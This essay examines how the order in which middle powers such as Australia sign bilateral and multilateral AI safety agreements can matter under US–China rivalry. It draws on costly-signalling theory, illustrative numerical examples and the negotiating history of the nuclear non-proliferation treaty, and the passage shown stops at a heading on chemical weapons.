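# The order of bilateral and multilateral AI safety agreements under US–China rivalry

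## What AI safety agreements are and who makes them

An AI safety agreement is a written commitment by governments or companies to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, for example by sharing what they learn about a model's abilities or by testing it before release. These agreements can have two parties or dozens, and almost all are voluntary. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time, work mainly in the United States and China, which are rival great powers. A third country that wants agreements on AI therefore has to decide in what order to sign with others, a choice called sequencing.

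Australia made at least five such agreements in 2026. On 5 March its industry ministry published one with Canada, the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). On 1 April the government signed one with Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. Anthropic's announcement (2026) is dated 31 March, the date in California. An agreement with Britain followed on 25 May. On 21 September Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and leaders from nineteen other countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). On 15 November Australia and eight other states joined the United States in the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appeared in *Secure Foundations* (Tulsa Today, 2026).

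Signing dates are an incomplete guide to the order in which Australia pursued its agreements. According to a ministerial brief from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), an assistant minister met Anthropic in August 2025 and met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in New Delhi on 18 February 2026 to advance the memorandum. Australia was therefore already negotiating with the company before it signed with Canada. *Australia Joins Global Pact to Secure Critical Minerals Supply Chains* (de la Cruz, 2025) reports that Australia had also signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on technology supply chains, on 12 December 2025. An account in which Australia turned away from Washington in September and back in November omits this earlier commitment.

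The major partner is the great power on which a state most depends for security, markets, chips or models. For Australia that is the United States, which makes China the rival. A statement by either counts as a reaction only if it is on record and came after the signature. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that Donald Trump vowed on the Saturday, two days before the Call appeared, not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. His vow therefore expressed his general position and was not a response to Albanese.

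Signing an agreement can lead to retaliation or lost access abroad, opposition at home, or a narrower choice of future partners. Eight weeks after the Call, the United States signed alongside Australia in San Francisco, so Australia had not lost its place in the coalition, though it could still have come under private pressure. The dates of the five agreements do not show whether any one of them helped or hindered the next.

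### Two parties, a few, or many

A bilateral agreement has two parties, which can be two governments, two institutes, or a company and a government. A minilateral agreement joins a small, selected group of states. A multilateral agreement joins many states and usually stays open to more. Scholars often define "multilateral" more strictly. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, adopts the political scientist John Ruggie's definition, under which three or more states coordinate their relations by general principles that specify "appropriate conduct for a class of actions". By this definition, the number of states matters less than whether the same rule applies to all of them in the same situation.

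The two ways of counting can give different results. The San Francisco Declaration has ten states behind it, well above Ruggie's minimum of three, but all of them already belonged to Pax Silica. It is therefore minilateral in the sense that matters for sequencing, because its members were chosen. The Call for Control had signatories from only twenty countries at its launch, but it is multilateral because its sponsors left it open to the leader of any other country.

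Most of the countries on both lists are middle powers, states with some weight in AI or diplomacy that cannot match the United States or China. Their usual instrument with a single partner is the memorandum of understanding (MoU), a written statement of intended cooperation that normally has no legal force. The Australian–Canadian MoU illustrates how light these commitments are. The two departments "may" cooperate in listed areas, and they gave themselves 30 days to name the officials in charge and 180 days to write a workplan. Neither owes the other money, they settle disputes by consultation, not in court, and either can leave on six months' notice. The MoU also doesn't authorize sharing classified information, which is a real restriction if the finding to be shared is that a model can help with a weapon.

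AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, do the practical work. Some have changed their names, and Britain's is now the AI Security Institute. Others barely existed when their governments signed agreements on their behalf. When Australia agreed in May 2026 to a partnership between its institute and Britain's, it was still setting its own up, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

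### Four kinds of commitment

People use "AI safety agreement" for promises of very different weight, and it helps to pull them apart.

- **Exchanging information**: the parties tell each other about capabilities, risks, test methods or accidents. Nobody has to change a product.
- **Testing models jointly**: two or more bodies examine the same model, or at least develop the tests together. Somebody has to grant access.
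- **Adopting common standards**: the parties measure models in the same way or hold developers to the same rules. A government gives up some freedom to write its own.
- **Accepting limits on development**: a party agrees not to build or release something that it otherwise could. This is the expensive one, since a competitor may go ahead.

Australia's bilateral agreements of 2026 and the Call for Control contain the following.

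| Agreement | Information | Joint testing | Common standards | Limits on development | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia–Canada MoU (March) | Yes | Joint research on testing tools and methods | Coordinated work towards them | None | Not binding |
| Australia–Anthropic MoU (April) | Yes, with the safety institute | "Collaborations", no details | None | None | No legal effect |
| UK–Australia MoU (May) | Yes | Joint research on how to test | Shared best practice | None listed | Published overview lists aims only |
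| Call for Control (September) | Asks for shared incident reports | Asks companies for tests before release and independent evaluation | Asks governments to coordinate them | None | Not binding |

Clause 12.1 of the Canadian memorandum rules out binding rights and obligations. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) is similarly "not intended to have legal effect". The Call creates no UN agency and no mandatory testing regime, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The San Francisco Declaration fits the scheme badly because it mostly concerns economic security, a related subject. Its signatories agreed on the need to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure, and they resolved to set up working groups, including a proposed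 one for security and resilience.

The column for limits is empty. The Call comes closest to setting one by proposing an international institution that would convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds, but the leaders specified neither the thresholds nor what the states would do then. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* noted that the signatories did not outright suggest a slowdown. Testing before release could hold a model back, but only after a legislature had made it mandatory. Albanese wanted more than he signed, and Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* reported that he also urged the United States and China to agree on a global pact similar to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. A middle power can ask for such a pact but cannot provide it.

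The European Union's AI Act is, as Natorski notes, the first international regulation of AI with legal force. The EU has institutions that can legislate for its members, but no institution has that power over the United States and China.

### The summits and the United Nations

The first of the public forums was the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1–2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. The signatories recognised both AI's "enormous global opportunities" and its potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to keep studying the risks together and to meet again. In terms of the four kinds of commitment, this is information exchange and an intention to do more.

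At the Seoul summit of 21–22 May 2024, a smaller group of governments signed the Seoul Declaration. It included the leaders of ten countries, among them Australia, and the EU, but not China. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made a more demanding commitment at the summit. They agreed to define thresholds of intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This commitment limits development, at least on paper, but it was voluntary and each company set its own thresholds.

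The Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025 had a broader agenda and a new name, the AI Action Summit. Some sixty countries, including China and India, signed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain attended but refused to sign. The Norwegian government's *Cabinet minister Karianne Tung attends summit on artificial intelligence in Paris* lists the American vice president, J. D. Vance, among the participants. In his speech at the summit, Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Britain's stated objections were almost the opposite of a complaint about too much regulation, though some commentators at the time saw London as following Washington.

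New Delhi hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed its closing declaration, which relied on voluntary initiatives. None of the four summits produced a binding text, so signing or refusing to sign has mostly been a statement of position. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, spoke at a side event on 20 February. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises her as saying that smaller states cannot dictate the rules for systems that originate elsewhere, but can turn scientific findings into policy and work with others on compatible standards. Switzerland will host the next summit.

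The United Nations has moved more slowly, with nearly every state taking part. According to a UN timeline, an advisory body called for global governance in 2023, and the Global Digital Compact of 2024 provided the mandate for what followed. In August 2025 the General Assembly established two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of forty experts who assess the evidence but do not write rules. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and other interested parties, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel warned in June 2026 that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and in September it issued a brief on the loss of human control. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief together with the Call for Control and encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according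 to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Neither body can inspect a model or bind a state. The Call's signatories asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification, which would need much broader powers than either body has.

### Why middle powers depend on the United States or China

Building frontier models costs more than a middle power can spend. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the expected capital spending of five American companies in 2026 at over $700 billion, while the EU's tender of July 2026 for up to seven very large AI computing sites is backed by at most 10 billion euros of public money. According to Uppsala University (2026), middle powers must choose between adopting foreign systems, at the mercy of whichever states control them, and holding back, at the risk of falling irreversibly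 behind. Countries that develop their own models can still depend on foreign chips. Japan's Noetra project plans to train Japanese models for robots and industry on about 27,500 processors from the American firm Nvidia, within reach of American law. Access can also stop quickly. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls. Australia had signed its memorandum with Anthropic in April. Chinese developers offer a partial alternative by releasing near-frontier models that others can run and adapt at very low cost, but regulators may not accept a Chinese system inside a hospital or a power grid. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, Finland's foreign minister compared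 computing power with emergency stockpiles, in that a country should know where it comes from, who controls it and what happens if it loses access.

Many of these states already rely on one great power for military protection. Chatham House, a London institute, argues that full alignment with one side can be the most rational course for a state under acute threat. It cites the United Arab Emirates as a state that aligned from a position of strength, giving up hopes of technological independence for privileged access to American AI and investment in data centres. The Emirates still signed the Call for Control. An aligned state has little room for manoeuvre if its patron's priorities shift, and it loses the rival bloc's technology and markets. But a state that buys from everyone may arouse suspicion on all sides. Brookings forecasts that Washington could respond to even a careful joint effort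 by middle powers with licence conditions on chips, stricter cloud contracts or pressure through security relationships. The United States also depends on these states to some extent. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and American industry needs memory and materials from South Korea and Japan. Brookings advises those countries not to use such positions as threats, arguing that this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

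## Why the order of agreements can matter

A great power cannot see the intentions of a country that depends on it. If that country signs an AI agreement with the rival power, it may only want to compare test results, or it may be preparing to change sides. The great power has to guess which, and it may act on the guess before the country has signed anything else. The order of signing can therefore change what happens even when the final set of agreements is the same. Order can also matter without any suspicion, because the founding members of an agreement may set terms that later members have to accept, and a text that two governments have already worked out is easier for the next pair to use. Political scientists developed these arguments for military crises, arms control and trade, and they apply to AI agreements only by analogy.

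### What a partner can infer from a signature

Any state can promise loyalty, so a promise is convincing only if a disloyal state would hesitate to make it. The economist Thomas Schelling worked on this problem in the 1950s, when the United States wanted others to believe that it would fight for distant interests. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, describes Schelling's solution as tying one's own hands, making it impossible or very hard to back out.

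*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs. A leader who ties his hands does something that will hurt him only if he fails to follow through, typically because people at home punish him for breaking a commitment. A leader who sinks costs spends resources at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops, and can't recover them whatever happens next. Both are costly signals, acts that reveal intentions because an insincere actor would lose too much by taking them.

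In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war, probably because a leader with tied hands loses nothing if nobody challenges the commitment but has to pay for troops in any case. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that mobilisation does both at once, since a state must pay for it regardless and also becomes more likely to win. When the model includes both effects, leaders can benefit from bluffing. Fearon had already acknowledged that the logic ruling out bluffs does not seem to apply in every real case.

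A non-binding MoU fits neither of Fearon's categories well. Either side can easily leave the Australian–Canadian memorandum, so signing it barely ties their hands. The only sunk costs are some officials' time and perhaps a minister's travel. A government that abandons a well-publicised MoU may be somewhat embarrassed, but few voters would probably punish it over test methods.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two categories. The first, instalment costs, suits an MoU better. These are fixed costs that a state will pay in the future whether or not anyone challenges it, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's territory. An MoU that leads to a permanent joint programme has such costs, although a government can stop paying them. The second category is reducible costs, which a state pays at the outset but can recover if it keeps its word. The cost of building a laboratory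 for joint testing comes close to this if the laboratory is useful only when the cooperation goes ahead.

Quek then tested all four mechanisms in experiments. Sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. This evidence suggests that attaching a small budget to an MoU would do little to convince a suspicious partner, unless the government could recover the money only by cooperating.

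Politicians appear to respond to costly signals, as the theory predicts. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, reports a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both of Fearon's signals affected how the members judged another side's resolve, though individuals differed in how credible they found the signals. A government therefore can't assume that signing an agreement will affect every leader in Washington or Beijing in the same way.

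Some evidence also suggests that a signature alone has little effect. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, cites statistical work by Yoram Haftel on bilateral investment treaties, which developing countries sign in the hope of attracting foreign capital. Investment responded only to treaties that both sides had ratified, not to those they had merely signed. An MoU is normally signed but not ratified. Even full treaties are sometimes broken, and Martin cites a finding that members of military alliances break their commitments about 25% of the time in war.

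An agreement that demands little of its signatories can still be informative, because signing it can have serious consequences outside the document. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) showed that a statement can convey information even when making it takes no resources. States know that a threat may permanently change how others see their intentions, so a state that makes one anyway is probably resolved. Similarly, a country that signs an empty MoU with the rival risks its partner's goodwill, which a loyal country would usually avoid doing. Signing an equally empty MoU with the partner risks nothing, so a country that intends to drift away could sign it as easily as a loyal one. An MoU with the rival can therefore be strong evidence of drift, even if an identically worded MoU with the partner would be only weak evidence of loyalty.

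### The same two agreements in two orders

An invented example shows how this could make the order matter. Suppose a major partner thinks there is a 30% chance that a country is drifting towards the rival and a 70% chance that it is loyal. Drifting countries sign an AI agreement with the rival 80% of the time, compared with 20% for loyal ones. Drifting countries sign with the partner 40% of the time, compared with 90% for loyal ones.

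Of 1,000 such countries, 300 would be drifting and 700 loyal. If the agreement with the rival comes first, 240 drifting countries and 140 loyal ones sign it, so the probability that a signatory is drifting is 240 out of 380, or 63%. Of these signatories, 96 drifting countries and 126 loyal ones then sign with the partner. Among the countries that sign both agreements, the probability of drifting falls to 96 out of 222, or 43%.

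If the agreement with the partner comes first, 120 drifting countries and 630 loyal ones sign it, and suspicion falls to 16%. The same 96 drifting and 126 loyal countries then sign with the rival, so suspicion is again 43%.

| Order of signing | Suspicion at the start | After one agreement | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival, then partner | 30% | 63% | 43% |
| Partner, then rival | 30% | 16% | 43% |

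Suppose the partner retaliates as soon as its suspicion exceeds 50%. A country that signs with the rival first provokes retaliation and may never reach its second agreement, because a partner that has begun to punish it could refuse to sign. If the country signs with the partner first, it gets both agreements and avoids retaliation.

The order determines whether the partner retaliates only if its threshold is between 43% and 63%. A more tolerant partner, with a threshold above 63%, would accept either order. A more suspicious one, with a threshold below 43%, would retaliate under either order, although a country that began with its partner would have some time before that happened.

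The example also depends on the partner reacting between the two signatures. If the country announced both agreements on the same day, suspicion would rise from 30% to 43% without first reaching 63%. Advance notice could have a similar effect if the partner believed that the second agreement was coming.

The example also assumes that signing with its partner doesn't change a loyal country's 20% chance of signing with the rival. In practice, the partner's agreement might contain a clause that discourages dealings with the rival. A loyal country that signed with the rival despite such a clause would look worse than the example suggests. Alternatively, loyal countries might feel safe enough after reassuring their partner to deal with the rival more often, which would give the partner less reason to be alarmed when they did.

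The most serious objection is that drifting countries can copy the reassuring order. If signing with the partner first is known to prevent retaliation, a country that plans to drift has a strong reason to do it. Suppose such countries start signing with the partner 90% of the time, as often as loyal ones. The partner's agreement then carries no information. Suspicion stays at 30% after the country signs it and jumps to 63% when the country signs with the rival, so retaliation is only delayed. Partial copying can be enough. In the example, final suspicion passes 50% once drifting countries sign with the partner more than 52.5% of the time. Slantchev (2014), in teaching notes on signalling, points out that tough states can suffer because they cannot separate themselves from weak ones. Loyal countries would be in that position here.

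Martin's model suggests a remedy. In it, one state decides whether to join an institution, a second state decides whether to cooperate with the newcomer, and the newcomer then either keeps its word or cheats. The second state does not know beforehand whether the newcomer is reliable. If joining is free, reliable and unreliable states both join, and membership reveals nothing. The second state then cooperates only if its existing trust is high enough, which Martin expresses as

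p > d / (b + d)

where p is the probability that the newcomer is reliable, b is the benefit of cooperation and d is the loss from being cheated. If being cheated costs twice as much as cooperation is worth, p has to exceed two-thirds.

Entry requirements can separate reliable newcomers from unreliable ones. The burden of meeting them must be greater than what an unreliable state would gain by joining and then cheating, but less than what a reliable state would gain from lasting cooperation. Only reliable states then join. If the burden is too light, some unreliable states still join, and if it is too heavy, even reliable ones stay away.

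A great power could in principle use an AI agreement in this way, by asking for something that a loyal country would accept and a drifting one would usually refuse, such as matching its export controls. If only 10% of drifting countries and 90% of loyal ones signed with the partner, suspicion after both agreements would be 16% instead of 43%. But the demand makes the agreement much less attractive to a middle power that values its freedom of choice. An MoU that asks for little is easy to get, so it does little to reassure.

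### Starting with the most willing states

Agreements among many states also raise the question of which states to invite first. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, observed that many multilateral organisations start with far fewer members than their designers eventually want and expand over time. Downs and his co-authors argued that one reason is that starting small can be a rational choice. If the states most willing to cooperate go first, they can agree on deeper terms than the full group could. Depth here means how far an agreement requires its members to change what they would otherwise do.

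Five hypothetical states want agreements with depths of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. On this invented scale, 2 might mean exchanging reports of accidents and 8 might mean banning the release of untested models. Each state would accept a shallower agreement than it wants but would veto a deeper one. If all five negotiate together and must agree unanimously, they get a depth of 2, because the most reluctant state blocks anything deeper. The two most willing states can agree on 8. Adding the third lowers the depth to 6, and adding the fourth lowers it to 4.

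An agreement between two states at a depth of 8 is not obviously better than one among five at a depth of 2. Multiplying depth by the number of members, a crude measure, gives 16 for the pair, 10 for all five, and the highest score, 18, for three states at a depth of 6. For AI, it also matters which states join. If the two keenest states have no frontier developers, their ban on untested models may keep some products out of their markets, but it doesn't directly stop anyone from building them. The United States and China, whose restraint would matter most, could easily be the states that want depths of 4 and 2.

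Starting with a few members helps in the long run only if later members cannot weaken the agreement. Suppose the founders agree on 8 and then admit the other three, giving each newcomer a full say over the terms. The depth falls to 6, then to 4, then to 2, and the group ends up where it would have been if all five had started together. The founders can prevent this by requiring newcomers to accept the existing text and by keeping a veto over any change. The state that wants 6 must then choose between joining at 8 and staying out. It joins if being outside is worse, which is more likely if members share something that outsiders can't get, such as test results or access to models. If outsiders receive the same benefits anyway, they can stay out and leave the burden to the founders.

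Scholars also disagree about how common the conflict between depth and membership is. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade regime, cites several studies that found little support for it. It also cites Michael Gilligan's argument that the conflict should disappear if members can set their policies at different levels. In the example, the five states would then adopt 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 in a single agreement, and none of them would have to wait.

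The case for starting with a few willing states is strongest for promises that are useful even when others promise less. For example, a country learns from publishing its own accident reports even if its neighbours do not publish theirs. None of the Australian agreements contains a promise of this kind. Starting with a few states works badly for limits on development, because a state may refuse to stop at all unless its competitor stops at the same point.

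### Tailored terms and the cost of many negotiations

A sponsor that wants reluctant states to join from the start can offer them something in return. Thompson and Verdier (2014), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, modelled the choice between making all states the same offer and making each a separate one. A uniform offer has to be generous enough for the state with the highest cost of compliance, so the others receive more than they need. Thompson and Verdier call this excess the member surplus. Separate offers avoid it, but each has to be negotiated, monitored and maintained.

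Suppose a sponsor wants all five states at a depth of 8 and must pay each state one unit for every step beyond the depth it would choose. The states need 0, 0, 2, 4 and 6 units. Separate agreements therefore cost 12 units, while a uniform treaty pays each state 6 units, or 30 in total. The difference of 18 units is the member surplus. If each negotiation costs 1 unit, the total is 17 units for the five separate agreements and 31 for the treaty. If each negotiation costs 5 units, the totals are 37 and 35, so the treaty is slightly cheaper.

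The number of bilateral negotiations grows quickly when every state wants an agreement with every other, because n states form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Thompson and Verdier give the example of 100 countries, which would need 4,950 negotiations. Ten AI safety institutes would need 45. Nine would be enough if one institute signed with each of the others, but the others might not want it to hold that central position, particularly if it belonged to a great power.

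A standard text makes each agreement easier to negotiate. Governments have concluded more than 2,700 bilateral investment treaties, and Thompson and Verdier attribute this partly to the model texts that most investor countries offer as a starting point. The order of signing has a modest practical effect here, because later parties can copy the text of an early agreement, including any preferences its drafters wrote into it.

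Even without rivalry, a country may worry that if it signs a bilateral agreement early, a later signatory will get better terms. Trade negotiators addressed this with the most-favoured-nation principle, under which a country that lowers a tariff for one partner extends the lower rate to the others with the same status. Thompson and Verdier note that this made countries more willing to negotiate concessions bilaterally, because more generous deals with others would not reduce the value of their own. An early signatory of an AI agreement could ask for a similar clause on access to models or test results.

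According to Thompson and Verdier, separate agreements should dominate when negotiation takes little effort and the burden of compliance varies widely between states, and a single treaty should dominate in the opposite case. When negotiation takes a lot of effort and the surplus is also large, they expect a mixture of both, with more states left out. Verdier (2008) had made a related argument about nuclear proliferation, in which states with a low burden of compliance join on the treaty's terms alone. He saw bilateral diplomacy as part of a multilateral system rather than its opposite.

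By this reasoning, exchanges between AI institutes could remain bilateral for a long time, since the texts are similar and few domestic interests are involved. Limits on AI development would be much harder because they would place a heavy burden on the United States and China but almost none on countries without frontier developers, and because cheating would be difficult to detect. The model would predict special terms for the great powers, or a treaty without them.

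However, a sponsor may not know how much of a burden compliance places on each state. Every state then has a reason to exaggerate its burden to get a better offer, and separate negotiations lose their advantage. Thompson and Verdier conclude that a uniform offer is better under these conditions, because each state reveals something about its true burden by accepting or refusing. Governments that keep their most capable models secret would be well placed to exaggerate.

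In Thompson and Verdier's model, the sponsor makes all its offers at the same time, and the other states then answer simultaneously. Thompson and Verdier therefore explain which mixture of agreements to expect, but not which one should come first. They mention earlier work on free trade by Philippe Aghion, Pol Antràs and Elhanan Helpman, in which a leading country chooses whether to negotiate with others one after another or all at once. They also concede that past choices can constrain later ones. States that have chosen a multilateral approach may find it difficult to go back to a purely bilateral one, even if that would be more efficient.

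### Whether it is safer to sign alone or in a group

One reason to begin with bilateral agreements is that they attract little attention. Two departments can agree on how to test a model without demanding anything of the great powers, and if a partner objects to a clause, officials can change it without reconvening twenty governments. Thompson and Verdier note that side deals similarly let a sponsor justify special concessions separately and more privately than in a common treaty. Close partners may also understand each other better. Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* cites a classic economic result that costless messages can be more precise when the two sides' interests are more closely aligned. A private explanation to a friendly government may therefore do more good than a public statement.

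Countries can't always keep an agreement quiet, though. Many governments publish their memoranda, as Australia did, and a major partner with close intelligence ties may learn of an unpublished one anyway. An agreement that a country tried to hide would probably look worse than one it announced.

The opposing argument is that a country that signs alone is easy to punish. Its partner knows whom to blame and can act without upsetting other countries, whereas a group can share the punishment. Suppose a great power will impose 12 units of punishment regardless of who signs, divided equally among the signatories. A single signatory suffers all 12, three suffer 4 each, and six suffer 2 each.

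Signing as part of a group also reveals less about a country's loyalty than signing with the rival alone. In the signalling example, drifting countries were four times as likely as loyal ones to sign with the rival. If a country instead joins a broad declaration that 80% of drifting countries and 60% of loyal ones would sign, the partner's estimate of the chance that it is drifting rises only from 30% to 36%, well below the 50% at which the partner retaliates. This protection weakens if the group is small or if the partner regards it as the rival's project.

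The evidence that signing as a group protects countries is weaker than the arithmetic might suggest. Thompson and Verdier note that developing countries could negotiate as a group in the Doha Round of world trade talks, where they had a better chance of resisting pressure from richer countries. But retaliation after signing may work differently from pressure during negotiations. More importantly, a great power may not have a fixed amount of punishment to divide among the signatories. If it can impose 12 units on each of six countries, they suffer 72 units in total and signing together protects none of them. It could also single out one country as a warning to the rest. The measures that Brookings thinks Washington might use, such as licence conditions on chips, look easy to aim at a single country. Signing together works best when punishing the signatories also hurts the great power, for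 example because it would lose customers or military bases in each country it punished.

Even if the punishment is fixed, the countries still have to form the group, and one of them has to sign first. Suppose the agreement is worth 5 units to each of the six countries. The burden of signing is 12 units for a country that signs alone, 6 each if two sign, and 4 each if three sign, so signatories come out ahead only once there are three of them. All six would like to belong to the full group, but each has a reason to wait until at least two others have signed, so they may wait indefinitely.

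Joining one at a time is especially hard on the first country to sign. Suppose the great power imposes its 12 units every month, split equally among the signatories, and one more country signs each month. Over six months, the first signatory suffers 12, then 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and 2 units, a total of 29.4, while the last suffers only 2. If all six had signed in the first month, each would have suffered 12. The total is 72 units either way, so the order changes only how the countries share it, but that may be enough to stop any country from signing first.

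Several arrangements could break the deadlock. The countries can all sign on the same day, as the leaders who launched the Call for Control did. They can also sign an agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined, as some draft AI treaties do. This protects early signatories from being bound alone, but not from a great power that punishes them for signing. A country that is unusually hard to punish can go first, or the others can compensate whichever country goes first.

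The theories can conflict over which states should sign first. Downs and his co-authors would start with the states that want the deepest agreement, while the logic of shared punishment favours starting with those that can best withstand retaliation. A middle power that cares a great deal about AI safety may also depend on American chips and troops, in which case its enthusiasm is not a sufficient reason for it to sign first.

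## Earlier agreements on weapons and climate

The nuclear non-proliferation treaty (NPT), which Albanese held up as a model for AI, began as a text that the United States and the Soviet Union worked out privately and other states then amended. The chemical weapons ban and the Paris climate agreement also followed deals between two great powers. The landmine ban went ahead without the United States, Russia or China. Because nobody can rerun these negotiations in a different order, any claim that the order mattered has to rest on what the negotiators wrote and did.

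### Nuclear non-proliferation: a shared draft that others changed

The idea of a nuclear non-proliferation treaty came from a small state, Ireland, which sponsored a UN resolution calling for one in 1961. Harries (2015) explains in *Disarmament as Politics* that serious talks had to wait until both superpowers wanted a treaty. The main obstacle was an American plan for a NATO nuclear force that would have given West Germany a share in nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow settled that problem only in late 1966. The superpowers therefore began their bilateral work with a multilateral mandate already in place.

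In December 1966 the two sides tentatively agreed that states with nuclear weapons would not hand them over and that other states would not acquire them, which was the core of the treaty. The United States had told its allies about the talks without consulting them on the wording. According to the official history by the American Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), the news provoked a sharp reaction, and the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, publicly attacked the chief American negotiator, William Foster. It took several months of discussions to reassure West Germany that the treaty would not prohibit NATO's nuclear planning or the American weapons stationed in Europe. West Germany, which depended on the United States, doubted it for much the same reason that a great power doubts a dependent country in the signalling models.

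The two governments submitted their drafts to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva on 24 August 1967. Foster had offered to present a single joint recommendation, but the Soviets declined, so the drafts were separate documents with identical wording. Neither contained an article on safeguards, the inspections that check whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons. West Germany, Italy and their partners wanted to keep inspections by Euratom, their own atomic energy body. Moscow objected that allies would be inspecting one another and wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to carry out the inspections.

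On 19 September Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, proposed four changes. He accepted the core prohibitions but thought the draft should require more of the nuclear powers. Other non-nuclear states, including some American allies, made further requests over the following months.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Mexico: nuclear powers must negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" towards listed steps, including an end to all nuclear tests | Article VI requires negotiations "in good faith", without a list or a deadline |
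| Sweden: add "nuclear disarmament" and "at an early date", and mention a test ban | Both phrases are in Article VI, but the test ban is only in the preamble |
| Mexico: nuclear powers have a "duty" to help others use nuclear energy | Parties undertake to "facilitate" exchanges, a wording from Nigeria |
| Mexico: recognise regional nuclear-free zones | Accepted as Article VII |
| Mexico: share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions through international bodies | Accepted as Article V, but nuclear powers may also arrange this bilaterally |
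| Japan, Italy and others: regular reviews and no permanent treaty | Reviews at five-year intervals and an initial term of 25 years |
| India: inspect the nuclear powers too | No obligation, though Washington and London volunteered some civilian sites |
| Brazil: let non-nuclear states build peaceful explosives | Refused |
| Sweden: allow withdrawal if disarmament stalls | Refused |

American telegrams, many of them published in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018), show that the superpowers gave way to win votes. The treaty had to go through the UN General Assembly, where Mexico and Sweden could win over other states. On 22 September 1967 Foster's agency still regarded a disarmament article as non-negotiable. Six days later the delegation in Geneva warned that many non-aligned states would treat the response to Mexico as a test of whether the superpowers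 meant to force an unchangeable text on them. The Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, saw little harm in the article, since "we will be negotiating here for many years". When Sweden asked for stronger wording in February 1968, the State Department accepted it mainly to gain non-aligned support.

States bargained over the order of meetings. Twenty-one countries proposed a conference of non-nuclear states for March and April 1968, before the Assembly would take up the treaty. After failing to stop it, the superpowers agreed to support the proposal, and its sponsors moved the conference to August. Foster also suggested to Roshchin that the superpowers consult on whether key non-nuclear states were joining before either completed its ratification. Roshchin later made clear that West Germany was the state that mattered.

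The General Assembly commended the treaty on 12 June 1968, with 95 votes in favour, and it opened for signature on 1 July. India refused to sign. Brazil and Argentina abstained in the vote, and *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* (1968) records that they would not support a treaty that prohibited their own peaceful nuclear explosions. France and China did not join until the 1990s (National Security Archive, *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, 2008).

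Some of the non-nuclear states' gains in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have weakened. The original 25-year limit had made their renunciation of nuclear weapons look conditional, but they gave up that limit in 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. British officials had promoted the treaty's review conferences as a chance to "hold a pistol to the heads" of the nuclear powers. Sweden's Alva Myrdal asked at the time what would happen if a review found progress unsatisfactory, which the treaty does not specify. L'Orient Today reported that the 2026 review conference was the third in a row to fail to adopt a text.

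Harries offers the strongest rival explanation for the treaty's success, that most states joined for their own security. They disliked being second-class, but they disliked the prospect of nuclear-armed neighbours more, and American allies also had a promise of nuclear protection. On this view, the concessions mainly made signing easier to defend at home. India's case fits, since the new articles did not change Indira Gandhi's mind. But Harries also thinks it would have been exceptionally difficult, perhaps impossible, to get enough signatures without Article VI, and Japan's foreign minister told Foster something similar in May 1967. American records show that pressure from non-nuclear states changed the text, but establishing whether those changes produced the signatures would require archives in Tokyo, Rome and elsewhere.

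### Chemical weapons: a bilateral trial run

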